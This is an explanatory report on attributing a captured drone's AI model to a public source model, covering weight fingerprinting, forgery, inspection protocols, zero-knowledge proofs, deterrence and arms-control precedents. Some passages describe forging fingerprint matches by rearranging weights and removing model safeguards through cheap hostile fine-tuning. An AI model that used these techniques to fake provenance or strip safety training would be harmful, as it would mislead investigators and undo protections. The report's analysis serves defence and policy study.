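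Text marks can also be forged. Yoon and colleagues mention attacks that imitate a provider's mark to frame that provider. Behavioural signatures are no safer, since a forger can train another model on Linnet's answers until it shows the same patterns of behaviour.

Weights are harder to fake, but a tiny p-value doesn't guarantee that one model was built from the other. Zhu and colleagues' exact test uses only the order of the paired units. In the earlier five-unit example, the partners of Linnet's units in an unrelated model were 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. A forger with a copy of Linnet can calculate the same pairs and move the unrelated model's units into the matching order. The partners become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the test gives a perfect match, although the model behaves exactly as before and contains none of Linnet's weights. In a sense the result is correct, because the forger used Linnet to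 arrange the other model, so the two files are no longer independent. Zhang and Goldstein's test on the embedding tables should have the same problem, since a forger can rotate an unrelated model to align with Linnet.

PDF looks vulnerable too. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights changes the spread of both, so a forger could change some of the curves at will.

Investigators can catch these tricks by checking how similar the paired units are, as well as whether they are in order. In a real derivative, each unit usually still closely resembles its partner, whereas in a rearranged model the best available partners would be only slightly more alike than chance. Plain cosine similarity after alignment shows this difference, and Zeng and colleagues' AWM should too. Zhu and colleagues' second test also resists simple rearrangement, because moving a unit moves its gate and up weights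 together. To defeat all of these methods, the forger would have to make the weights themselves resemble Linnet's across many layers, which would make the model at least partly a copy of Linnet.

None of this helps if somebody tampers with the drone after the crash. A government that holds the wreck could write a Linnet derivative onto the drone's storage and invite experts to examine it. Every test would correctly report a match. The only protection is to have people the accused side trusts copy the storage before anyone has had a chance to change it.

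### Choosing a rival's model

A weapon's maker can throw suspicion on another country without forging anything, by downloading that country's best-known model and building on it. If a drone's maker does this with Linnet, the tests will correctly trace the drone's model to Linnet, but it would be wrong to conclude that Linnet's home country had something to do with the drone.

Better fingerprinting can't fix this, because the weights would be the same whatever the maker's motive. A more accurate test would make the frame-up more convincing to anyone who confuses the two questions.

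A match with a public model is very weak evidence of the maker's nationality, even if nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose 30 percent of drone makers in Linnet's home country would start from Linnet, and 20 percent of those elsewhere. A match then multiplies the odds that the maker is from Linnet's country by 1.5, which would raise an investigator's estimate of that probability from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If more makers elsewhere choose Linnet to hide their origin and their share rises to 30 percent, a match is no evidence of nationality. If their share rises further, a match becomes slight evidence that the maker is from another country.

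Developers already choose models with little regard for which country they come from. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on an American model, and the American company NVIDIA built much of its Nemotron family on Chinese ones. Investigators who find Linnet in a drone would learn more about who built the drone by examining the circuit board, tracing the money and identifying who had access to the workshop than they would from the model.

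## How could rival states compare models without handing them over?

Suppose the government that recovered the drone announces that the drone's model came from Linnet. The ministry it accuses says the match was made up, and other governments can't tell who is right. An outside party needs to repeat the comparison, but both sides have reasons to refuse.

The accuser may not want to share the captured weights, because they would help others fool the drone. It may also not want to reveal a planted question that it hopes to use again. The ministry won't want anybody to read the weights of models it still flies, and neither government would accept a result from the other's laboratory.

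Linnet is public, so anyone can download the reference copy, and the drone's model is the only secret file in the comparison. If the source had been a private model, its developer would also have had weights to protect.

Arms inspectors once faced a similar problem with missiles.

### A missile in a sealed canister

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. That covered the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, where each missile would sit in a sealed canister on its launcher. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, American negotiators worried that a canister might hide an SS-20.

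Accounts differ on how alike the missiles were. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes their first stages as identical. The paper it reports on, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), describes the missiles as externally identical. The treaty text, as printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987), let each side build a permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned missile's stage. If that clause was written for the SS-25, "identical" is too strong.

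An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three. Inspectors could tell them apart from outside the canister by measuring the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at two Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. At later inspections both sides recorded the data, and the Soviets had to open any canister whose reading wasn't within 50 percent of the benchmark.

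The test could be this crude because three warheads would give a much higher reading than one. If an SS-25 gave a reading of 100, anything from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give about 300.

Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings. This gave them some protection against a canister doctored to give the right reading. If one canister in nine hid an SS-20, a single inspection would find it 11 percent of the time, and six inspections would find it about half the time.

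The superpowers later agreed on radiation detectors in similar detail. The START treaty of 1991 required the inspecting side to let the other side buy or examine its detectors before first using them, according to the United States Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. An agreement in the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission specified the detectors' design, including the gas inside them, and set a counting time of about 150 seconds.

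### From wreck to finding

No agreement seems to set out how to inspect a captured model, but the missile rules and the disputes over language models suggest how an inspection might work.

The soldiers who find the drone photograph it, leave it switched off, put it under a numbered seal and record everyone who handles it. Their government invites technicians from a country the ministry accepts, ideally before anybody opens the computer. If the drone has already spent a week in a field workshop, the custody record has to include that.

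With observers watching, the technicians copy every bit of the storage through a device that blocks any changes to it. They hash the copy, and everyone writes down the result. If the accuser later swaps the file, the hash won't match. This works even if the storage is encrypted. The technicians hash the encrypted data, and the accuser later produces the key without explaining how it got it. Nobody could realistically invent a short key that decrypted the same data into a different working model.

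Before running any test, investigators list the public models that had a suitable design and were available when the drone was built. The list includes Linnet's known relatives, such as the hobbyist's livestock version, and some controls.

Both sides examine the test software and agree on which version to use, which layers it reads and what score counts as a match. For Zhu and colleagues' exact test, a p-value limit of 0.000005 would keep the risk of any accidental match among 200 candidates below one in a thousand.

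For tests without exact p-values, investigators would need benchmarks, as the missile inspectors did. *HuRef* (2023), which introduced the weight fingerprint of the same name, shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Most of its 28 separately trained models scored close to zero against each other, but two sizes of OPT scored 46 percent. The lowest score between the first Llama and one of its derivatives was about 83 percent. A threshold of 40 percent would therefore have produced a false match, while 60 percent would have separated these models correctly.

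If investigators can only query the suspect model, they could set the threshold the way *One Token Is Enough* does. The paper splits one model's answers into two halves and compares them to measure how much answers vary by chance, then compares answers from different models.

A second laboratory repeats the comparison from the hashed copy. Along with the drone's model, it receives a known derivative of Linnet and an unrelated model, all under code names so that its staff don't know which one came from the drone. If the laboratory misses the derivative or matches the unrelated model to Linnet, its result doesn't count.

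The ministry receives the scores, the candidate list and the software, and has a fixed time to respond. It might name an older model that both Linnet and its own model descend from, ask the neutral laboratory for another test, or open its training records, as Upstage did. The report then includes only what the comparison can support, such as "the weights on this storage share an origin with Linnet". It does not identify who built the drone. After INF inspections, both team chiefs signed the report and each side kept a copy. In a model comparison, a ministry that disagreed could add its objections to the report.

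Countries at war are unlikely to send observers to each other's laboratories, so the neutral technicians may be the only outsiders present.

### Registries and sealed commitments

To prepare for an investigation, an archive could keep a dated copy of every major public model long before anyone finds a drone. This wouldn't require any ministry's cooperation, and investigators would still have the original Linnet if its developer replaced the file or went out of business.

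Developers could also use a cryptographic commitment to register the secret questions that mark their models without revealing those questions. Before releasing a model, the developer publishes a short number that reveals nothing about the questions, but it can't later claim that the number stood for different ones. When it reveals the questions, anyone can check that it chose them before the release, which would help expose some forged matches.

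Armed forces could register their own models too. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests hashing a weapon's software after an inspection so that later inspectors can check that nobody has changed it. He also proposes limiting inspections to the relevant subsystems, since states won't open a whole weapon. In a drone, that would mean inspecting the target detector, which may be the part its owner most wants to hide.

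With an ordinary hash, a drone whose model somebody had retrained in the field would fail the check even if the change was innocent.

Xu and Sheng suggest a hash that preserves similarity and apply it to their refusal vectors. It compares the vector with a set of random directions and records a 1 for each direction within 90 degrees of the vector and a 0 for each of the others. For two vectors θ degrees apart, each digit has a θ/180 probability of differing. Two related vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so about 14 percent of their digits differ, or about 37 in a 256-digit hash. Unrelated vectors are roughly perpendicular, so about half of their digits differ, or about 128.

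A ministry could deposit its model's 256-digit hash instead of the model itself. Because the ministry could deposit a different model's hash, Xu and Sheng add a proof that the hash came from the owner's weights.

### Proving a result about secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement about secret data is true without showing them the data. HuRef proposes using one to verify a model's fingerprint. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, computes the fingerprint in private, and attaches a proof that the calculation was correct and used the committed weights. The published fingerprint is a computer-generated picture of a dog, and related models produce similar pictures.

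A simpler version in the same paper would be more useful for a dispute between states. The owner calculates how similar its private model is to a public one and proves that the result is correct. Anyone with a copy of Linnet can check the proof.

Either government could use such a proof. The accuser could show, without releasing the captured model, that it matches Linnet. If the observers make the commitment when they copy the storage, they also know that the proof is about the drone's file. The ministry could prove that a model on its server doesn't match.

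The best available timings are for a different calculation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to prove how well a secret language model predicts a 512-token passage. On one Nvidia A100 processor, committing to a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights took 138 to 206 seconds, and producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof took 131 seconds. Checking the proof took under half a second in every case.

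The researchers estimated these figures for a complete proof by timing the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and adding up the results. At their rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, committing to an 8-billion-weight model like Linnet would take 17 to 19 minutes, short enough for an inspection. HuRef's fingerprint relies mostly on multiplying matrices, one of the faster steps in Liang and colleagues' tests, so proving it may also be fast enough.

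In their scheme, the model's owner has to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the owner can't train the model to pass. Committing first could also protect a planted question. Once the ministry had committed to its assistant's weights, Linnet's developer would reveal the question, and the ministry would have to prove how likely its model was to give the planted answer. The ministry would learn the question too late to change the committed model, but it could still train the answer out of the next one. *Fingerprinting Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) points out this weakness in its own method for image models and proposes zero-knowledge proofs so that checks can be repeated without revealing the secret.

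Other schemes try to directly prove where a model came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a model started from a particular public model and was trained by an approved procedure, with a registry to record the commitments. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a layer-by-layer proof that committed weight differences connect a base model to its fine-tuned version. Either might help a state show that it had built on a permitted model, but the trainer has to produce the proof, and a contractor trying to hide a model's origin won't produce one.

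Proving every step of training is also slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights. A thousand steps would take ten days, and Linnet has about 800 times as many weights as that network.

The most serious weakness is that a proof applies only to the committed weights. A ministry could commit to an innocent model and load a different one onto its drones. HuRef considers the risk of a company doing this to its customers, and proposes that customers be able to demand proof that a particular reply came from the committed model. Nobody can demand that proof from a drone in flight, so inspectors would have to choose drones at random from the ministry's stock and check which model is on them.

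### A machine both sides trust

The most obvious alternative is to put the private model and Linnet on one computer in a neutral room, have the computer report "match" or "no match", and then destroy the computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a "mutually trusted data center" for a related task, checking that a training record leads to a particular set of weights. It rates the idea's feasibility as medium and estimates that it is one to six years away.

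The hard part is that both states must trust the computer that compares the models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique can adequately protect a chip against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the chip's design, the chemical treatment of its silicon or the parts inside its package, and nobody could patch the chip afterwards.

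One safeguard is to restrict what leaves the room. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while the 8-bit version of Linnet contains 64 billion bits. Even a sabotaged computer could reveal very little through that answer, if it had no hidden radio and the staff couldn't carry anything out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests on-site staff with limited outside contact, and says such low-tech measures could work sooner but need more political will.

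Revealing exact similarity scores is riskier. If the accuser could submit any file as a candidate, it could design files to measure the secret weights in different directions. With enough scores, it could reconstruct much of the model. Both the trusted machine and the zero-knowledge version should therefore accept only public models from the agreed list.

Cankaya and colleagues' own design does not need a processor that both sides trust. It records the traffic in and out of a data centre, using a splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre so the side under inspection can see exactly what the inspectors receive. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result. Inspectors could use the same method to choose one of 100 drones. If one side picks 37 and the other picks 81, the total is 118, and they use the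 last two digits and inspect drone 18. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the design in a few months, but it leaves the examination of secret data to a separate secure facility, which somebody would still have to build and both sides would have to trust.

### Where software differs from a missile

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron readings used in arms treaties, which trained experts could check independently. Researchers can't yet examine a network and predict harmful behaviour with comparable confidence. But it is much easier to determine whether two sets of weights share an origin, using measurements that experts can repeat.

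Making those measurements on a rival's model is harder than measuring a missile. Neutrons passed through the missile's canister without the Soviets having to supply anything. A model's weights normally stay inside the computer, so unless the accuser has captured that computer, the accused has to supply the file and could supply the wrong one. The accused could also replace a drone's model before an inspection and restore it afterwards, which would be much harder to do with a missile.

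The missile inspectors could also look inside a canister when a reading was doubtful. This let them identify the missile without learning how to build one. By contrast, anyone who can copy a model's weights has the whole model.

The biggest difference is that the neutron reading distinguished a permitted missile from a banned one, whereas a weight fingerprint would match both the crop surveyors' version of Linnet and the contractor's, because it is designed to match models despite fine-tuning. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that civilian and military uses of general-purpose models are hard to tell apart because converting the models takes so few resources. His examples include a medical model that somebody could adapt for battlefield triage.

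Inspectors would therefore also need an agreed test of what a model does. A detector that labels tanks would be fairly easy to classify as military, but one that labels "vehicles" could be used to count tractors or choose targets.

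## What is attribution worth to a treaty, compared with prevention?

A treaty could ban drones that choose their own targets, regardless of where their software comes from. The contractor's drone would break that ban by choosing its own targets, whether or not anyone traced its software to Linnet. A match with a source model helps a treaty only if one of the treaty's rules depends on where a model came from, who was allowed to have it, or what somebody declared about it.

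### Four findings a match could support

The most useful finding is probably that a restricted model has leaked. Suppose an export agreement lets a developer supply a powerful model to twelve approved recipients, and investigators find its weights in a drone that belongs to none of them. To show a leak, they need a match with a reference copy from the developer, proof that the model was still restricted when whoever adapted it for the drone obtained it, and a comparison with its public relatives. They need the comparison because related models can match each other. Mistral built Miqu on Llama 2, for example, so a drone model built on Llama 2 would match Miqu too. The drone's model has to be clearly closer to the restricted model than to any model the public could download.

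If the developer had planted a different mark in each copy, investigators could also find out which recipient lost the weights, though not how.

A match can also contradict a state's declaration. If a ministry has declared that its engineers trained a model from scratch, a strong match with Linnet refutes this once a second laboratory has repeated the test and investigators have ruled out a shared ancestor. Suppose instead that a state has declared that one of its own models has only civilian uses, and the weights turn up in a drone. If the state had published the weights, anybody could have put them there. If it had kept them private, either the declaration was false or somebody stole the model, and investigators need evidence about who owned the drone and when the conversion took place.

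A treaty might require developers to mark models before releasing them. Inspectors could check this by testing the published file, without recovering a weapon. A recovered drone could lead them to a release that nobody had checked, but the lack of a mark in the drone's model would prove little, because a contractor's fine-tuning may have erased it. To accuse the developer, inspectors would need a dated copy of the original release, the secret that reveals the mark, and the date the rule took effect. They would also have to check that the developer had published the unmarked file, since someone else could strip the mark and upload the result.

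Finally, matches from many weapons could show that people are converting one family of models unusually often. A treaty body could use this finding to decide which developers to talk to about their next release. It wouldn't need to accuse anyone, so it doesn't matter that anyone could have downloaded the model.

The further evidence is statistical. Suppose investigators test 200 recovered weapons and ten match the Linnet family. If the test wrongly flags 2 percent of unrelated models and catches 90 percent of derivatives, about four of those ten matches are probably false. The recovered weapons may also differ from the rest, since encrypted and server-based systems will be missing. A popular model will turn up often simply because it is popular, so investigators should compare how often it appears with its share of civilian use.

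### Who broke the rule?

For the other findings, the value of a match depends on how many people could have had the weights. Suppose investigators equally suspect two ministries of building the drone. The first was one of the twelve recipients of the restricted model, and the second had perhaps a 2 percent chance of getting a copy some other way. If both were equally likely to use the model once they had it, a match to that model raises the probability that the first ministry built the drone from 50 to 98 percent. If the drone's model came from Linnet, which both ministries could download, the probability stays at 50 percent.

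A treaty could forbid armed forces to use certain public models. Matching a drone's software to one of these models would prove that the drone contained a forbidden model, but investigators would need other evidence to show which government owned the drone. Captured crew, purchase records and intercepted orders might provide it. A maker's habit of using the same circuit board might also help, although a government could frame a rival by using the rival's usual parts, just as it could by using the rival's best-known model.

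### The deterrence argument, premise by premise

Attribution can't undo a conversion, but the prospect of exposure might discourage the next one. For that to happen, all of these have to be true:

- A rule that binds the state forbids the conversion.
- Somebody recovers a system and can read its model.
- A test matches the model to its source.
- Other evidence ties the system to the state.
- Other governments accept the finding and impose a penalty.
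- The penalty is large enough, given how unlikely it is, to outweigh what the state gains.
- The people who order the conversion expect all this before they decide.

To see which premises matter most, suppose investigators have a 0.3 chance of recovering a readable system. If they do, they have a 0.95 chance of matching it, and after a match they have a 0.5 chance of tying it to the state. Nobody has measured these probabilities for military AI, so they are only illustrative. The chance of getting through all three steps is:

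0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.1425

Suppose also that other governments always punish a state once investigators identify it, and that the state keeps the benefit of the conversion even if it is punished. Exposure then deters the state only if 0.1425 times the penalty is more than the gain, so the penalty must be more than about seven times the gain. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

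| Change | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 7.0 |
| Match rate rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.149 | 6.7 |
| Recovery rate doubles to 0.6 | 0.285 | 3.5 |
| Chance of tying it to the state rises to 0.75 | 0.214 | 4.7 |
| Other governments act on only half of the findings | 0.071 | 14.0 |

Better fingerprinting barely helps deterrence, because the match rate was already close to 1. Recovering more drones or reading more of their storage would help far more.

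The recovery rate also depends on how many weapons the state uses. If investigators have a 0.3 chance of recovering each drone in readable condition, and the ministry flies ten, they have about a 97 percent chance of recovering at least one that is readable. The required penalty then falls to about 2.2 times the gain. This assumes that the chances are independent, which would be wrong if the ministry encrypted all the drones. Still, attribution looks more promising against a weapon that an army uses in large numbers than against a prototype, and it is weakest against an assistant on a guarded server.

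Even with perfect recovery and matching, investigators would tie only half of the systems to a state, so the penalty would still have to be twice the gain.

False accusations weaken deterrence. If a state that obeys the rule has a 2 percent chance of being punished anyway, breaking the rule raises its risk by only 12.25 percentage points. The penalty then has to be more than eight times the gain to deter a violation. This is another reason to demand very strong matches.

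It is harder to estimate whether other governments would impose the penalty. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. He suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt they could accept, and technical experts can't decide that for them. Daley's example comes from early 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from seismic data. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

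A further penalty may also do little to deter a state already under heavy sanctions. Russia faces sweeping export restrictions because of the war in Ukraine, and one more penalty for using a prohibited neural network might not change its behavior.

A deeper problem with the deterrence argument is that the gain in the calculation is only what the ministry saves by starting from Linnet, not the value of the drone. If Linnet saves the ministry $1 million, a penalty a little above $7 million should be enough to deter it from using Linnet, and other governments could probably impose that. But the ministry could respond by training its own detector and flying the same drone, so the treaty would have deterred the copying without preventing the weapon.

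The risk of being traced would probably not stop a ministry from building a small detector, because a competent team can cheaply train one from scratch instead of using a released model. Deterrence could achieve more with large models that few organisations can afford to make, because a ministry that gave up the source model might have to give up the military system too.

### Safeguards against retraining

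Preventing conversion would avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody would have to recover a drone or identify its owner. It would also work sooner. Daley, writing about monitoring computing power, says that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". This applies even more to attribution, which usually begins after somebody has used the weapon.

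One approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025 with text about biological threats. Casper and colleagues, a team that includes O'Brien, report that filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The safeguard lasted through thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

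Wallace and colleagues, however, found that filtering did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that filtering works better when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering than when they target narrower scientific topics or simple habits, such as refusing harmful requests.

The other approach is to change the training method so that the model resists later tampering. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have repeatedly undone current methods of safety training and "unlearning" (training a model to forget something). Researchers who design more resistant methods often claim their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Outsiders found a limit of several hundred steps, which may not be far from those claims, because each step usually processes a batch of examples.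 At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps.

The contractor would exceed that number without trying to, because ten passes through 5,000 aerial photographs, again at 32 per step, take more than 1,500 steps. Methods that withstand more steps also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

These experiments mostly concern language models and dangerous knowledge, and military conversion may be harder to prevent. Filtering leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data, but the contractor can train the model further on its own photographs of tanks. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the need for training data would be, but it would be a small one for a defence ministry with years of combat footage.

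The ministry could fill gaps in its assistant's knowledge without retraining it, by giving it the relevant field manuals. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper to read.

Military retraining is also difficult to block without blocking lawful retraining. A crop surveyor who teaches Linnet to recognise a new model of tractor does almost exactly what the contractor does with tanks. A safeguard could stop both by preventing Linnet from learning any new vehicle, but one that allowed the surveyor's retraining would probably allow the contractor's too. Biology is an easier case, because most users of a general chatbot don't need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

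Developers can also use a split deployment, in which some of the model's layers run on the user's device and the rest stay on the developer's server. This would be a real obstacle for the contractor, whose drone has to work without a radio link. But Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion, and that nobody yet understands well how much harder it is to reconstruct a larger one. They treat split deployment as a stage before full release that lets the developer watch how people use the model, so the contractor would face this obstacle only until the full release.

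| Measure | When it acts | How it fails | Burden on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before release | The converter supplies what the developer left out | The model also misses some harmless material |
| Tamper-resistant training | During conversion | Longer or different fine-tuning wears it down | General ability may suffer, and honest retraining may become harder |
| Keeping layers on a server | Until full release | Attackers rebuild the missing layers | Users need a connection and the developer's permission |
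| Matching weights | After somebody recovers a system | Nobody gets readable weights, or the converter didn't use a released model | Almost none, unless a false match leads to an accusation |

Filtering has proved burdensome in practice. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A weight fingerprint requires nothing from the surveyor.

Breaking a safeguard usually costs too little to make much difference to deterrence. Suppose Linnet saves the contractor $1 million and removing its safeguards costs $50, in line with Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars. The contractor's gain falls to $999,950, and the penalty needed to deter it falls by about $350. A safeguard that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to break would matter, but no public result shows a cost close to that for an open-weight model.

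Safeguards have some value against people who lack skill or patience, and a developer can use them together with attribution. The few thousand steps of fine-tuning that defeat a safeguard are far too few to remove a weight fingerprint, so investigators can still try to identify the source if prevention fails.

So far, developers of open-weight models report little use of data filtering or tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues reviewed the reports for ten popular language models and found that six included at least a few sentences on filtering data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that private companies have limited reason to invest in such work, and a treaty could give them more.

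### What tracing has achieved elsewhere

States have tried to trace nuclear material, explosives and rifles for decades. The results suggest what a treaty on military models could expect.

Nuclear forensics compares the isotopes and impurities in a sample with those of known materials. In Iran, it helped to expose a false declaration and later supported part of the state's defence. Iran had claimed that it developed its centrifuges without foreign parts. After inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of highly enriched uranium there in 2003, Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported components. Pakistan later supplied components for comparison, and in 2005 the IAEA reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

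That comparison depended on Pakistan's cooperation. Without reference material, even a detailed analysis may fail to identify a source. Bulgarian customs officers seized a small amount of highly enriched uranium at the border in 1999, and an American laboratory worked out much about how it was produced but never publicly identified the plant. Investigators of AI models have an advantage because anyone can download the reference copy of an open-weight model. That availability also makes a match less useful, because it does little to narrow down who built the military system. Identifying a uranium plant would normally identify a government, since very few states can make highly enriched uranium.

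Governments have also tried to use nuclear forensics as a deterrent. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold it fully accountable for passing weapons or material to others. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, but nobody can tell how much forensics contributed to that, since secure storage, intelligence work and the difficulty of the task would also explain it.

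The 1991 Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives is the closest precedent for a rule about watermarks. States negotiated it after a bomb made with plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. It requires member states to ban making plastic explosives without one of a few listed chemicals whose vapour dogs and machines can detect.

However, the convention's marks are for detection, as its full title says, and not for tracing. Every factory picks from the same short list of chemicals, so the vapour shows that a suitcase contains plastic explosive but not who made it. Switzerland has gone further and requires explosives makers to add particles that identify the manufacturer. For AI models, the convention is a precedent for making producers add a mark, but not for using that mark to find a culprit.

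The convention also gave states three years to use up, destroy or mark most unmarked explosives, and fifteen years for those held by their armed forces and police. These deadlines work for explosives because people use them up and they deteriorate in storage. Unmarked copies of Linnet, however, will still work in fifteen years, and no government can collect them.

The number of bombings the convention prevented is hard to estimate. Bombers can avoid the mark by making their own explosives, as the men who attacked London's transport system in July 2005 did. A ministry could avoid tracing in much the same way by training its own detector instead of building on a released model.

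Small-arms tracing comes closest to what investigators would like to do with drones. Under the International Tracing Instrument, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, states agree to have every new weapon marked with its maker, country of manufacture and a serial number, and to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years. A government that seizes a rifle can send the details to the country that made it and ask where it went. The instrument isn't legally binding, and a state can withhold an answer on grounds such as national security.

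Tracing of this kind has produced striking results, though outsiders did much of the work. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that records weapons in war zones, published a study of arms it had documented in the hands of Islamic State. One was an anti-tank missile that a Bulgarian factory had sold to the US Army and that Iraqi forces recovered about two months after it left Bulgaria. The serial number and the exporter's records showed where it had been, and the organisation concluded that the United States had supplied such weapons to Syrian opposition groups in breach of the terms of sale. The finding embarrassed the US government, but no treaty body seems to have imposed a penalty.

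Investigators could trace that missile because it had a unique number and each legal owner had kept a record. Copies of a public model have no such numbers or records. The small-arms system would be a better guide for restricted models, if developers marked each copy and states agreed on how long to keep the list of recipients.

### What states have agreed so far

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

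Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. According to a Reuters report carried by The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries favour binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed. Under the new mandate, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

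The experts start with a good deal of existing text, but almost none of it covers where models come from. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the earlier group of experts, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It would prohibit their use if their effects can't be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It would also have states test the weapons, keep them under human control and train their users. It doesn't require anyone to mark a model, record its source or disclose that source.

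Two of its provisions come close to addressing attribution. States should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies its targets, and they must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Both would leave the evidence about the contractor's drone with the government that ordered it.

The word "traceability" appears later in the talks, but it seems to mean something else. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at an online consultation in January 2026 complained that previously agreed wording on traceability was missing. By July it was in the draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes one paragraph as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability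 in the "operation and functioning" of these weapons. This most naturally means that someone should be able to reconstruct what a weapon did, for instance from a log of its detections and commands. Such a log might show why a drone attacked the third vehicle in a column without showing that the drone's model came from Linnet.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's complaint that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair's summary of the report covers human judgement, risk reduction and responsibility for what the weapons do, but doesn't mention marking or the origin of models. Russia told the same meeting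 that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

States would probably strongly resist letting inspectors compare weights. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye, according to another United Nations transcript, stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Türkiye didn't mention weights, but a government that won't share its source code is unlikely to hand over a finished target detector.

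In that session the chair also recorded that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. Rules based on that description would apply to the contractor's drone but not to the ministry's assistant, which engages no targets. Neither result would depend on a match with Linnet.

A marking or provenance rule would therefore be a new proposal, and it would need the consent of countries that have just refused a mandate for binding rules. States could start by testing the methods together, which would be easier. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear tests before negotiators put them into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He warns that two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as parallel national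 or unofficial exercises. For weight comparisons, a first round could use published object detectors and public photographs, so no government would have to reveal a weapon.
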